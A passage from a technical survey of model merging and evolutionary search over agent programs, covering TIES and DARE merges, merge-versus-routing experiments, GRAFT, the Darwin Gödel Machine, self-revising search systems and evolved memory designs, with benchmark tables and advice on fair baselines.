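The plain average shrinks the large changes to weights 1, 2 and 4 to a third of their size, while TIES keeps them at full size. But TIES drops Q's change to weight 3, so the child may be worse at any skill that depends on it.

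Trimming usually does little harm by itself. Yadav and colleagues found that specialists across eleven tasks performed about as well with only the largest 20 percent of their changes. The table shows average scores after merging specialists into one model. If a method had settings, they were tuned on validation data. T5 models process language and ViT models process images.

| Model | Separate specialists | Plain average | Task arithmetic | TIES |
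|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Base | 82.8 | 65.9 | 73.2 | 73.9 |
| T5-Large | 88.8 | 59.6 | 73.3 | 76.9 |
| ViT-B/32 | 90.5 | 65.8 | 70.1 | 73.6 |
| ViT-L/14 | 94.2 | 79.6 | 84.5 | 86.0 |

TIES was the best merging method in all four cases, but it still scored 8 to 17 points below the separate specialists. It hasn't always beaten simpler methods. In Xu and colleagues' tests, task arithmetic averaged 38.0, DARE 37.7, TIES 36.8, and the unmerged models 20.4. DARE drops a random share p of each parent's changes and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p) to compensate.

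### Evolving the merge recipe

People who merged models used to choose the settings largely by intuition. In *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (2024), Akiba, Shing and colleagues at Sakana AI used evolutionary search instead, and they searched two spaces.

The first search space contains the mixing weights. Akiba and colleagues combined TIES with DARE and gave each layer its own settings for how many weight changes to keep and how strongly to mix them. CMA-ES then evolved these settings, using the merged model's score on a task as the fitness.

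In the second space, the search leaves the weights unchanged and chooses a path through the parents' layers, so text might pass through some layers of model A, then some of model B. With two 32-layer models and a path of 60 steps, there are 65⁶⁰ possible paths, or about 10¹⁰⁹, counting the option to skip a step. Early trials showed that many reordered or repetitive paths worked badly. The team therefore laid out all the layers in their normal order, repeated the sequence a few times, and used evolution only to choose which layers to include in each repeat. With three repeats, that leaves 2¹⁹², or about 10⁵⁸, paths. The parents don't need to share a base model for this kind of search.

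The search combined models that specialized in Japanese or in mathematics into a Japanese language model with mathematical skills. With 7 billion weights, it outperformed some earlier Japanese models with 70 billion on standard benchmarks. The result showed that evolution could find ways to combine skills from different fields, although the parent models had already acquired those skills through expensive training.

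Evolved merges can also fail to match the better parent. *Black-Box Optimization of Mixed Binary-Continuous Variables* (2026) tested seven merging methods on the GSM8K mathematics problems, and every merge scored below the better parent's 36.8 percent. The best merge reached 34.9 percent, the paper's own evolved merge 28.6 percent, and TIES 13.7 percent. The other parent, a general base model, scored only 6.7 percent, so it had little to contribute.

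### What the 2026 methods add

Every weighted average of ten specialists lies in a nine-dimensional slice of a space with billions of dimensions. One line of work tries to search outside the region between the parents. *Model Merging to Evolution* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents MERGEvolve, which starts an evolution strategy from a merged model. The strategy's random noise can move the weights in any direction.

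MERGEvolve merged ten specialists made from a model with 2 billion weights, then searched from the merge for ten generations of ten candidates. It scored highest on 9 of 12 tests, but all nine leads over the runner-up were under 2 points, and a single score on most of these tests has a standard error of about 1 to 1.6 points. The starting point made a much larger difference. Starting the search from the best specialist instead of the merge lowered the score on a reading test from 37.0 to 29.8 and the translation score from 14.1 to 4.3.

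Wang and colleagues also report that the evolved model correctly answered 14 percent of the ARC-Challenge science questions that all ten specialists had got wrong, which they treat as a new ability. But these questions usually have four choices, so random guessing would get about 25 percent right. On competition mathematics, where guessing rarely works, the figure was 2 percent.

*Darwin Family* (Kim, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that inspects the parents before searching for a merge recipe. A diagnostic estimates how much each part of each parent contributes to reasoning, partly by comparing its activity on reasoning prompts and ordinary ones. Fourteen numbers encode the recipe, and one of them sets how closely the merge follows the diagnostic. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, the merged model scored 86.9 percent and the better parent 86.2. Evolution without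 the diagnostic scored 84.4 percent, below both parents, and the diagnostic alone scored 85.6.

The company that built these models also tested them. The benchmark has only 198 questions, so the merged model's lead over the better parent is between one and two questions. On MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, the merged model scored 0.6 points below that parent. The gain from adding the diagnostic is larger and more convincing than the gain over the parents.

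Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity-Aware Evolution for Model Merging*, instead reward candidates for having more zero weights, which leaves room for the other parent's changes. The merged model's mathematics and multilingual scores averaged 0.484, compared with 0.464 for plain weight averaging. The mathematics score rose, while the multilingual score fell slightly.

Reducing the computation needed to score candidates may matter more than any of these refinements. Akiba and colleagues' search tested each candidate on 1,096 translated mathematics problems. *Model Merging* describes MERGE³, which cuts the computation for evaluation by up to 50 times. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates ability from answers to a few well-chosen questions. With a 50-fold reduction, the search would need only about 22 problems per candidate.

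With so few questions, a search can find recipes that score well on them by chance. *Bridging Spherical Black-Box Optimizers* (2026) reports that only some of the best merges on a small set of problems generalize. Its remedy is to keep several different high-scoring merges and test each of them once on the full set at the end.

### When Bayesian optimization is cheaper

To tune a merge, Xu and colleagues tried about 100 combinations of settings for DARE on each benchmark. This took 19 to 46 hours on one graphics processor and cost between $1,600 and $8,000, or roughly $16 to $80 per combination, including fees for having another model grade the answers.

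Bayesian optimization is designed for problems like this. It fits a statistical model to the results so far. The model predicts the score for any settings and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. The method then tests the settings that look most promising and refits the model with the new result.

Xu and colleagues compared Bayesian optimization with CMA-ES and other methods, allowing 40 tests for recipes with two settings and 60 for recipes with three. Bayesian optimization got closest to the best known recipe. CMA-ES didn't have enough generations to learn which combinations of changes worked.

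In *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization for Model Merging*, Agarwal, Bonagiri and colleagues (2026) compared Bayesian optimization with random search for merging models specialized in instruction following, mathematics and, in some cases, code. They measured hypervolume, the area or volume covered by a search's Pareto front, which is larger when the search finds better trade-offs between skills. The table shows four of their 12 comparisons, all on questions the search hadn't used. Values are comparable only within a row.

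| Merge | Number of settings | Bayesian | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, two parents, one mixing weight | 1 | 0.0659 | 0.0664 |
| Llama, two parents, TIES | 4 | 0.1145 | 0.0764 |
| Llama, three parents, TIES | 6 | 0.0429 | 0.0055 |
| Llama, three parents, separate weights for four blocks of layers | 8 | 0.0634 | 0.0289 |

Bayesian optimization won 11 of the 12 comparisons, although it tested slightly more merges (104 to 118, compared with 100 for random search). Random search was just as good when there was only a single mixing weight to set, but the choice of search mattered a lot when there were more settings. No merging method was best everywhere. TIES did best in three of the four combinations of model and skills but did very badly with random settings in the fourth, which may help explain its mixed record elsewhere.

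For a recipe with two to eight settings and a budget of about 100 tests, Bayesian optimization is the better choice. The case for evolution is stronger when each layer has its own settings or the search chooses a path through the layers, but neither study tested recipes that large. *Surrogate Benchmarks for Model Merging Optimization* (2025) offers a way to compare search methods with little compute, by predicting a merge's score from its settings without building the model.

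### Blending against routing

Averaging networks can dilute a rare useful trait, and a better search can't remove this basic weakness. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, compares the problem to an objection that Fleeming Jenkin raised against Darwin in 1867. Jenkin argued that if children were a blend of their parents, a rare useful trait would be halved in every generation until it disappeared. Biological inheritance avoids this because each gene is passed on whole or not at all.

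When a developer averages N models, a weight change that only one of them has shrinks to 1/N of its size. With three parents, the child keeps a third of the change, and averaging that child with two more models that lack it leaves a ninth. The skill that the change produced may shrink by more or less than this, because a network's output isn't proportional to its weights.

Training a child on samples from the parents' averaged outputs has a similar problem. Suppose one of four parents has a rare skill that appears in one of every 1,000 of its outputs, and the child learns from 100 samples. If the samples come from one parent chosen at random, the child has about a ¼ × 10 percent, or 2.5 percent, chance of seeing the skill. If they come from all four parents equally, the skill appears in one of every 4,000 outputs, and the chance is again about 2.5 percent. Adding parents makes the mixture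 more likely to include the skill but also dilutes it.

Routing, the alternative to blending, keeps every specialist intact and sends each question to the one trained for it. Gilestro tested both with adapters for list puzzles, string puzzles and arithmetic. A program marked each answer right or wrong.

Merging worked well on easy tasks. With a base model of 0.5 billion weights, the merged model scored 0.65 and the best specialist 0.59, averaged over five training runs. With 7 billion weights, the scores were 0.87 and 0.81 over three runs. Only the merged models could handle all three types of task. At the smaller size, a merge with TIES clearly beat the best specialist. The plain average beat the best specialist in four of the five runs, which wasn't statistically significant, and the two kinds of merge didn't differ reliably.

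On hard tasks, the average of the 7-billion-weight models scored 0.41, the same as the best specialist. Routing scored 0.50 and was ahead in all three runs. With a different base model of 1.7 billion weights, averaging scored 0.17, below the best specialist, and routing scored 0.33.

Gilestro attributes the difference to headroom, the gap between the blend's score and the score that the specialists could reach together. Diluting a specialist's change reduces performance only slightly if the base model can nearly do the task already, but a lot if the skill depends on that change. This explanation fits the results, but Gilestro didn't test whether the benefit of routing grows in proportion to the headroom.

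In these tests, every question went to the specialist trained on its type of task, but a real router would sometimes choose the wrong one. If wrongly routed questions always failed, the router in the hard 7-billion-weight test would need to choose correctly at least 82 percent of the time to match the average (0.82 × 0.50 = 0.41). In practice it could make somewhat more mistakes, since the wrong specialist sometimes gets the answer right.

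### Six generations of merging

Repeated merging may do serious damage even when a single merge does little. Gilestro tested this with three lineages of adapters on a base model of 1.5 billion weights. In each generation, every lineage inherited its parent's adapter, learned one new skill from 300 examples, and practiced its earlier skills on 150 old examples. The lineages learned the same six skills in different orders, so at first each had skills the others lacked. The table shows average final accuracy on all six skills over three runs.

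| Rule for merging | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Never merge | 0.80 |
| Merge only if the child beats the unchanged parent | 0.79 |
| Merge through generation 2, then stop | 0.79 |
| Merge with the lineage's own ancestor from three generations earlier | 0.66 |
| Always merge with another current lineage | 0.27 |

Forced merging did about as well as no merging for three generations, then its score fell from 0.65 to 0.27. Merging with an ancestor did much less damage, perhaps because the ancestor lacked only the newest skills and hadn't learned any of the others differently. But these lineages may also have merged fewer times, since they had no such ancestor at first.

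Lineages that could refuse a merge scored 0.68 early on, against 0.60 for those that never merged, but this lead was gone by the end. The lineages that could refuse turned down 44 percent of proposed merges in the first generation and all of them in the last. Stopping all merging at a fixed early point worked equally well, so the benefit came from stopping and not from picking good merges. One model that learned all six skills alone also reached 0.80. Merging therefore helped the lineages acquire skills sooner but did not raise their final scores.

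The cause of the collapse remains unclear. Two of the skills required different answers to similar questions, "yes" or "no" for one and "1" or "2" for the other. This conflict doesn't fully explain the collapse, because when the two skills were added only in the last two generations, accuracy started to collapse before then, in generation 4. The age of the adapters or the number of skills they held could be responsible, but both rose together, so the experiment couldn't separate their effects.

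The training examples may matter as much as the merging rule. In Gilestro's simulation of models that learn from their parents' outputs, the number of real examples added per generation determined how much variety survived, while their share of the training data hardly mattered. With m real examples among many more inherited ones, the surviving share of variety is about 2m/(2m + 1), which is two thirds for one example and 95 percent for ten. That formula covers variety as a whole, but reliably keeping a skill that appears in one of every 10,000 examples takes at least about 10,000 real examples per generation.

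### Predicting a bad merge

Conflict between parents still affects how much a single merge lowers performance. Gilestro trained two language models to sort lists, one in ascending order and the other in descending order, and gave them prompts that didn't specify a direction. Each parent scored 0.23 to 0.25 on these prompts. With fully conflicting training, their merges scored 0.02, 0.12 and 0.16 in three runs.

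Long training on different tasks did not cause this damage. When Gilestro extended the specialists' training from one pass over the data to 12, the merged model's score on their tasks rose from 0.76 to 0.95. The result was similar for small image classifiers. Two networks that had each forgotten half the classes scored about 0.50 alone, and the network made by averaging them scored 0.955.

These results suggest looking for conflicts in the parents' behavior rather than measuring the distance between their weights. To test this, Gilestro built 39 pairs of specialists, some with contradictory training, some with long training on different tasks, and some with shared training data but no conflict. Before merging each pair, Gilestro gave both parents the same questions and measured conflict as the share on which both were confident but gave different answers. Damage was how much worse the merged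 model performed than a system that sent each task to its own specialist.

Confident disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.46 with the damage. Neither the distance nor the angle between the parents' weight changes had a detectable correlation with it. The angle's correlation was initially 0.60, the highest of any predictor, but fell to 0.03 when Gilestro added pairs that shared training data without conflicting. The earlier correlation had reflected the shared data.

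A correlation of 0.46 is useful for deciding which merges to try first, but too weak to replace testing the merged model. Counting different answers did almost as well, at 0.45, so a developer who can't see a model's confidence loses little. With 39 pairs, the differences between individual predictors weren't statistically significant. The method's main advantage is that it saves computation. Twenty specialists form 190 possible pairs, but each specialist has to answer the questions only once.

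All of these results come from one author, who used models of at most 7 billion weights and three to five training runs per result. Most of the merging tests used artificial puzzles. The advantage of routing and the damage from conflicting training appeared in every run, so those findings are more reliable. The evidence for the six-generation collapse comes from one base model and one training method, and larger models might behave differently.

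### Merge, route or keep separate

A developer with several specialists can combine these findings into a short procedure.

1. Check that the specialists share a base model. If they don't, keep them separate. Layer paths are possible but much less predictable.
2. Give every specialist the same validation questions. Record the best specialist's score, and the score they would get together if each question went to the specialist trained for it.
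3. Read the questions on which they disagree. If the answers differ only in format, retrain one specialist to match the other. If the specialists follow opposite rules for the same request, keep them separate and assign each its own job.
4. Try the plain average first, then a few other recipes. Include the unchanged parents among the candidates.
5. Merge if the best merge beats every parent and comes close to the combined score from step 2. One model is simpler to run than several, and nothing has to choose between them.
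6. Route if the merge falls clearly short of the combined score and the system can reliably tell which specialist a question needs. A lead agent that hands out subtasks may already do this, and adapters on one base model take little extra memory.
7. If neither option beats the best specialist, keep the specialists separate.

In Gilestro's hard test, the best specialist scored 0.41, the average scored 0.41 and routing scored 0.50, which points to step 6. A merge that passes step 5 still needs a fresh test set and a separate check on whether the parents' safety training survived. A developer who merges again later should always compare the new child with the current model and keep the option of not merging.

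## Evolving agent programs with a language model

Merging combines models by doing arithmetic on their weights. Agent programs are text, so a language model can combine two of them by reading both and writing a third. This makes crossover workable for code, where cutting and joining programs at random usually produces something that doesn't run.

### Why splicing breaks programs and rewriting doesn't

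Take two invented agent programs. The first asks a model for an answer and then has it revise that answer.

```
draft = ask(question)
return revise(draft)
```

The second collects five answers and returns the most common one.

```
votes = [ask(question) for i in range(5)]
return most_common(votes)
```

Suppose crossover cuts both programs after the first line and swaps the endings. One child writes a draft and then tries to count votes that don't exist. The other collects votes and then tries to revise a draft that doesn't exist. Both crash. A language model that reads the two parents could write this instead:

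```
votes = [revise(ask(question)) for i in range(5)]
return most_common(votes)
```

This child revises every answer before the vote, so it uses the main idea of each parent. Swapping whole lines could not produce it, because the child has part of one parent inside a line of the other. A random cut is also made without regard to the names and data formats that one part of a program needs from another. A language model has been trained on enough code to keep most of these names and formats consistent.

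Meyerson, Nelson and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in a very simple form in *Language Model Crossover*. They list several parents in a prompt and let the model continue the text. The model tends to add another item of the same kind, which becomes the child.

The first test of this method used strings of six 0s and 1s and a model with 800 million weights. Three parents were enough to get new, valid strings reliably, and the share of valid children approached 100 percent as the number of parents rose. The model produced the most new strings with four parents and copied a parent more often with five. The children also resembled their parents, which selection requires.

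A language model adds little when the candidates have no grammar that ordinary crossover could break. In a search for a string of ten 1s, ordinary crossover with some mutation succeeded in all 20 runs, while language-model crossover succeeded in 16. The choice of model also matters. When Meyerson and colleagues evolved formulas to fit a dataset, a model trained on scientific papers did better than a general model of about the same size.

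### GRAFT: showing the model how the parents failed

*GRAFT* (Ebrahimi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to agent programs, as the earlier system AgentBreeder did, but also shows the language model records of the parents' runs. Unlike a score, a record of a failed run can reveal why it failed.

The search works as follows.

1. It starts with five hand-designed programs, runs each on 128 validation questions, and saves the score and a record of every run. One such program has three agents debate the answer, and another has a model criticize and revise its own work.
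2. It chooses two different parents by tournaments of three. With five programs and no tied scores, the two weakest can never win.
3. It gives a language model both parents' code and scores, with up to three successful and six failed runs from each. The records contain the program's answer, whether it was right, and any error message, but not the correct answer.
4. The model writes a complete child that should combine useful parts, fix the failures and add something new. Crossover and mutation therefore happen in one step. The model then checks its work and can revise it a limited number of times.
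5. The search makes two children per round and keeps the best five programs, old or new.
6. After about 15 rounds, or 30 children, the program with the best validation score takes the test.

The records cost nothing extra to collect because the search has to run the parents anyway.

Ebrahimi and colleagues illustrate the crossover with the Game of 24, in which a player must make 24 from four numbers, using each exactly once. Two parents each solve half the puzzles but fail in different ways. One checks that its answer equals 24. If the model is given only the parents' code and scores, the child it writes keeps this check and adds a step that doesn't address the failures. For 1, 3, 4 and 6, where a correct answer is 6 ÷ (1 − 3 ÷ 4), this child accepts 6 × 4, which equals 24 but leaves out two numbers. If the model is also given the failed runs, the child keeps the check and adds a second one,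 that each number appears exactly once, which rejects 6 × 4.

The table compares GRAFT's test accuracy with that of SwarmAgentic, the competing method with the highest average. Qwen3.5-35B both wrote the programs and did the work inside them.

| Benchmark | GRAFT | SwarmAgentic |
|---|---|---|
| ARC (puzzles about patterns in grids) | 58.0% | 55.8% |
| MGSM (school mathematics in 11 languages) | 91.6% | 89.9% |
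| Game of 24 | 99.2% | 90.2% |
| MBPP+ (short programming tasks) | 83.6% | 80.6% |
| SuperGPQA, science and engineering | 63.3% | 62.8% |
| SuperGPQA, hard calculations | 96.5% | 53.8% |
| Average | 82.0% | 72.2% |

SwarmAgentic tested 50 programs and GRAFT about 30, so GRAFT didn't win through a larger budget. But the hard calculations account for 72 percent of its lead. On the other five benchmarks, GRAFT averages 79.1 percent and SwarmAgentic 75.9 percent. The hand-designed debate program also scored 99.2 percent on the Game of 24, without any search.

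The ranking also depends on which model writes the programs. On CRUXEval-I, where the task is to find an input that makes a given function return a given output, GRAFT scored 53.9 percent and SwarmAgentic 62.0 when Qwen3.5-35B wrote the programs. When gpt-oss-120b wrote them, GRAFT scored 60.2 percent and SwarmAgentic 46.4.

### What the failure records fixed

To test the records, Ebrahimi and colleagues ran the same search without them on two benchmarks. Adding the records raised accuracy on MGSM from 56.7 to 91.6 percent. On ARC, accuracy rose only from 56.7 to 58.0 percent, a gain of two or three puzzles out of 200, which could easily be luck.

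Much of the gain on MGSM came from fixing the answers' format. The hand-designed programs had scored between 3 and 13 percent on these school mathematics problems, which suggests that the scorer was rejecting many answers for their form. Error messages in the failed runs pointed to the mismatch, and the best child programs converted their answers to the type the scorer required. One such fix can make many answers count as correct at once. In ARC, a wrong grid gives much less information about how to change the program.

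In a run on CRUXEval-I, the model developed such a repair over several generations. The hand-designed programs often predicted the right values but returned them as one bundle, so the function crashed because it lacked a second input. The model saw six failed runs from each parent, and three to five of each six had this error. In generation 5, the model added an agent that reports how many inputs the function takes, and validation accuracy reached 53.9 percent. In generation 10, it made the program unpack the bundle before calling the function, and accuracy reached 68.8 percent. The final program scored 68.0 percent on the test, compared with 41.5 percent for the best hand-designed one.

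Correct formatting improves a subagent, because another program has to read its output, but it doesn't improve the subagent's reasoning. A developer who spots the formatting problem could also fix it by hand in a few minutes.

GRAFT's validation scores also sometimes overstated its test performance. In a separate search on ARC, with a smaller model solving the tasks, the winning program scored about 63 percent in validation and 49.2 percent on the test. The 13.3-point gap was the smallest among the four methods compared. Luck in choosing among 30 candidates could explain up to about 9 points of it. The rest may have come from an easier validation set, or from repeatedly repairing programs in response to the same few failures.

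### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In GRAFT, a fixed model writes the children without any help from the evolving programs, but an agent that can write code could also work on its own program. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces this idea back to systems such as EURISKO, a 1980s program that modified its own problem-solving rules but relied on its user to remove the bad ones. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, would change its own code only after proving that the change was an improvement, but such proofs are infeasible for practical software.

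*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a benchmark. The search began with one coding agent that had one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files. It ran for 80 rounds and produced one new agent in each.

1. The search picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favoring those with high scores and few children. Every agent in the archive has some chance.
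2. The parent studies the logs of its own benchmark runs, proposes a new feature, and writes it into its own code to make a child.
3. The child attempts 10 tasks, which is enough to show whether it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest agents go on to 200.
4. Every child that still works joins the archive, even if it scores below its parent.

Each child has one parent, so this is mutation without crossover.

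On SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software faults, the best agent's score rose from 20.0 to 50.0 percent. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, it rose from 14.0 to 38.0 percent on the 50 tasks used in the search. On the full Polyglot benchmark, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent, a gain nearly a third smaller. The SWE-bench score is probably somewhat high too, because it was measured on tasks used in the search.

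The agents gained the ability to view a file by line number and to replace a single passage instead of the whole file. Later agents made several attempts at a task and had another model choose the best attempt.

Two simpler searches did worse. In one, the original agent wrote every change, and progress soon slowed. The other kept no archive and built each change on the latest working agent, so a bad change held back every later agent. The best agent's ancestors included two that had scored below their own parents.

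One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks. The agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. Hu and colleagues' single agent scored much higher on the same benchmark with Claude Sonnet 4.5, so switching to a newer model can raise the score more than 80 rounds of redesign can.

### Searches that revise their own rules

The Darwin Gödel Machine can change an agent but not the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. Its descendants include the Huxley-Gödel Machine and Hyperagents. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents can also change the procedure for modifying agents.

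Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Agentic Evolution*, use a separate agent to revise the search procedure. In their system, AEvo, the agent reads the history of the search and edits the procedure, for example by changing how it selects parents or what feedback it passes on. The search then runs for several rounds under the new procedure before the agent revises it again. The agent can't edit the scoring program.

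On Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line tasks, AEvo scored 53.8 percent and the Darwin Gödel Machine 44.3. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to ARC, AEvo scored 47.0 percent, the Darwin Gödel Machine 29.8, and the best earlier method 36.0. Each search ran for 20 rounds, but a round of AEvo cost about three times as much, so part of its lead may come from extra computation.

Being able to edit everything doesn't guarantee a better search. One task was to make a program run in as few processor cycles as possible. With GPT-5.4, the best program from Hyperagents took 3,015 cycles. Codex, an ordinary coding agent working by itself, reached 1,667, and AEvo reached 1,138.

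*Organon* (Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) goes further by having one agent both run the search and revise it. The agent decides how many candidates to try before it next reviews the results. It can then change the selection rule, the instructions for the subagents that write candidates, its own memory, or the tools it uses to diagnose problems. The official score and the limit of 100 candidates per task stay fixed.

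Some of the revisions corrected the agent's own mistakes. On one programming task, it had introduced a survival rule that mistakenly kept the five weakest candidates. After noticing this, it reversed the rule and brought back a discarded candidate, whose descendants included the eventual winner. On another task, it found that major redesigns succeeded only when they started from short programs, which the survival rule had been eliminating. It changed the rule to protect the best short program.

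Ahmed and colleagues compared Organon with three other search systems on 21 tasks. Organon scored highest on all ten tasks in ALE-Bench Lite, a set of difficult optimization problems from programming contests, and its average score was 20.5 percent higher than that of EvoX, the best of the other systems. It also did best on three of four tasks in speeding up code for graphics processors. It did less well on two geometry problems. When it packed 26 circles into a square, for example, the radii added up to 2.63531, slightly less than the 2.63599 for EvoX and the 2.63586 for a published solution from AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's program-evolving system.

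These results don't isolate the effect of the revisions. On 14 of the 21 tasks, at least 70 percent of the improvement came after the first revision. But the agent typically made that revision after only four candidates, when up to 96 percent of the budget remained, so most of the improvement would have come later anyway. The comparison also gave each system the same number of candidates but didn't count the computation Organon used to study its own search. Ahmed and colleagues leave controlled tests of individual revisions to future work, along with carrying skills from one task to the next.

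### Crossover between modules

Developers can also restrict crossover so that the parts of every child work together. *Learning from Research* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent program into five modules: the tool interface, context management (choosing what text the model sees), reusable skills, memories, and the workflow. Each module has a fixed interface, so any version of one should work with any version of the others.

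The ScholarEvolve system studies an agent's failures, finds research papers that address them, and has a coding agent turn selected methods into new versions of a module. It tests each version on 57 validation tasks with the other four modules unchanged. It chooses which combinations to build by adding up the gains of the separate modules, then tests the most promising combinations in full.

The sum of the modules' individual gains is useful only for ranking combinations. For an agent running on Qwen3.5-27B, the original program completed 67.8 percent of the validation tasks. Tested alone, the new modules in the best combination raised this by 4.7, 7.1, 5.9, 13.5 and 9.4 points. Adding these gains to the original score gives an impossible 108.4 percent. The combination actually scored 84.8 percent, less than half the predicted gain, presumably because several modules fixed the same failures.

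The best individual modules did not always make the best combination. Replacing a skills module that scored 75.4 percent alone with one that scored 73.7 raised the combination's score from 80.7 to 84.8 percent. The gain amounts to only two or three tasks, but it is a reason to test complete combinations.

The evolved program raised the completion rate from 69.0 to 81.4 percent on the Normal test set of AppWorld, where agents carry out tasks across simulated apps. Meta Harness, in which a coding agent revises the whole program in response to failures, reached 76.8 percent with the same amount of search.

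Better formatting was again the main source of improvement. Across the AppWorld test sets, failed attempts fell by 238, from 787 to 549, and failures involving an invalid response format fell by 286, from 492 to 206. Attempts that broke one of the task's constraints fell only from 91 to 89, and those that didn't retrieve all the necessary information fell from 77 to 70.

*Co-evolving Agent Architectures and Interpretable Reasoning for Automated Optimization* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a less rigid structure. Its agents turn business problems, such as scheduling, into mathematics and then into code. The search stores the steps of all its agents in one graph, and each agent is a path through that graph. Recombination creates new paths, which must pass through the analysis, modeling and coding phases in that order. Similar steps can merge only within the same phase, so a child agent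 can't write code before it has a mathematical model.

### Evolving a memory

A single component can also be a whole program. Assistants that talk to the same person for months need a memory that stores selected information from old conversations and retrieves it later. *Discovering Effective Agent Memory Designs through Program Evolution* (Ding, Cheshmi and colleagues, 2026) evolves complete memory programs from minimal starting points, including one that stores nothing. Evolution can change how a program builds the memory, retrieves evidence, and prepares that evidence for the model that answers the question.

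For each new candidate, a language model picks parents from an archive and writes a prediction of what the change will achieve. After the test, a second agent compares the result with that prediction and looks for the causes of failure. Its diagnosis goes into the archive for later candidates.

The search has two versions, one based only on accuracy and the other also on the cost of answering questions. The table shows results on LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long conversations, with GPT-4.1 mini running the memory and answering the questions.

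| Memory | Accuracy | Cost per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved for accuracy | 87.9% | $7.21 |
| Evolved for accuracy and cost | 85.2% | $2.03 |
| Whole conversation in the prompt, no memory | 80.9% | $12.54 |
| SimpleMem, best human-designed memory | 80.8% | $5.46 |

On LongMemEval, a second benchmark, the program evolved for accuracy alone scored 77.0 percent and cost $52.84 per 1,000 questions. The program evolved for both accuracy and low cost scored 72.3 percent and cost $5.76, about a ninth as much. These costs exclude the search itself. The accuracies are probably a little high because Ding and colleagues used the same questions to choose each final program and to report its score.

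The winning designs all kept the original conversations as well as any notes extracted from them, and handled different types of question differently. For a question about dates, for instance, one program has a language model extract the dates and then does the arithmetic in ordinary code. Removing the original conversations from that program's evidence lowered its accuracy by 12.2 points on LoCoMo and 6.5 on LongMemEval.

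### Do evolved designs carry over?

An evolved program is more valuable if it still works after the developer changes the model or the task. The table shows how finished programs performed when researchers moved them to a new model or task without evolving them further. The baseline is the original program for the coding and app agents, and the best existing method for the memory programs.

| Program | Evolved on | Moved to | Comparison | Evolved |
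|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| ScholarEvolve | AppWorld tasks | Tasks with unfamiliar apps | 49.6% | 63.6% |
| Memory, accuracy only | GPT-4.1 mini | Qwen3-30B | 70.0% | 78.6% |
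| Memory, accuracy and cost | GPT-4.1 mini | Qwen3-30B | 70.0% | 81.3% |
| Memory, accuracy only | LoCoMo | LongMemEval | 66.0% | 65.5% |
| Memory, accuracy only | LongMemEval | LoCoMo | 70.0% | 75.9% |

Most of the programs kept a clear advantage, but its size varied widely. The coding agent evolved on SWE-bench did nearly as well on Polyglot as the agent evolved there, while the Polyglot agent gained only 4.5 points on SWE-bench. Better tools for viewing and editing files help with almost any programming task. Polyglot mostly involves writing a single file from scratch, so evolution on it selects less strongly for the skills needed to repair a large project.

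On LongMemEval, the memory that evolved on LoCoMo did slightly worse than a simple method that searches old messages for similar text, but it beat all five human-designed memories, the best of which scored 59.5 percent.

Changing the model reversed the ranking of the two memory programs. On questions about time, both had scored 79.8 percent with GPT-4.1 mini. With Qwen3-30B, the first program, evolved for accuracy, fell to 43.8 percent and the second to 70.9 percent. The first leaves the answering model to work out what a phrase such as "last Tuesday" refers to. The second converts such phrases into dates beforehand, which may be why it depended less on the model's ability. The second program beat SimpleMem by 12 points at 35 percent of the cost.

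Parts of a program can carry over as well. Ding and colleagues took the module that prepares evidence for different types of question and added it to five human-designed memory systems. Accuracy on LongMemEval rose in all five, by 2.8 to 9.3 points. Mem0 gained the least because it often failed to retrieve the necessary information, which the module could not replace.

Ebrahimi and colleagues ran GRAFT separately for each combination of task and models, so their results don't show whether its programs would still perform well with a different task or different models. A developer who changes the model an evolved program uses should retest several candidates from the archive, since the previous best may no longer be the best.

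## Testing whether evolution earned its cost

An evolved agent program can score far higher than the program it started from, but a simpler search might have found one as good with a smaller budget. To check, the developer has to run simpler methods with the same budget and compare the results. Comparing the evolved program only with the starting one doesn't show whether evolution was a good use of the budget. Removing one part of the search, as Ebrahimi and colleagues did with GRAFT's failure records, measures only what that part adds.

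### Three baselines

| Baseline | How it spends the budget | What a lead over it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Requests new designs from the model, each without knowledge of the others, and keeps the best | Building on earlier designs helps |
| Repeated revision | Keeps one design, requests changes to it, and adopts any change that scores at least as well | A population, archive or crossover helps |
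| Tuning | Keeps the structure of one design and searches only over its numbers, such as how many votes an agent collects | New structure helps, beyond better settings |

A comparison should give every method the same model, instructions, starting design and scoring program. Such comparisons are rare. *Lineage Is Memory* (2026) cites an audit by Yang and Shi of 27 systems that evolve the code or settings of recommendation and ranking software. They found none that had been compared with a random search given the same budget.

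### What AlphaEvolve has achieved

The best case for evolution comes from AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind has used on its own infrastructure. It evolves programs in the usual loop and scores them with an automatic evaluator. A Gemini model writes each new version after reading some of the earlier programs. AlphaEvolve uses two of these models, a faster one to generate many ideas and a stronger one to generate better ideas.

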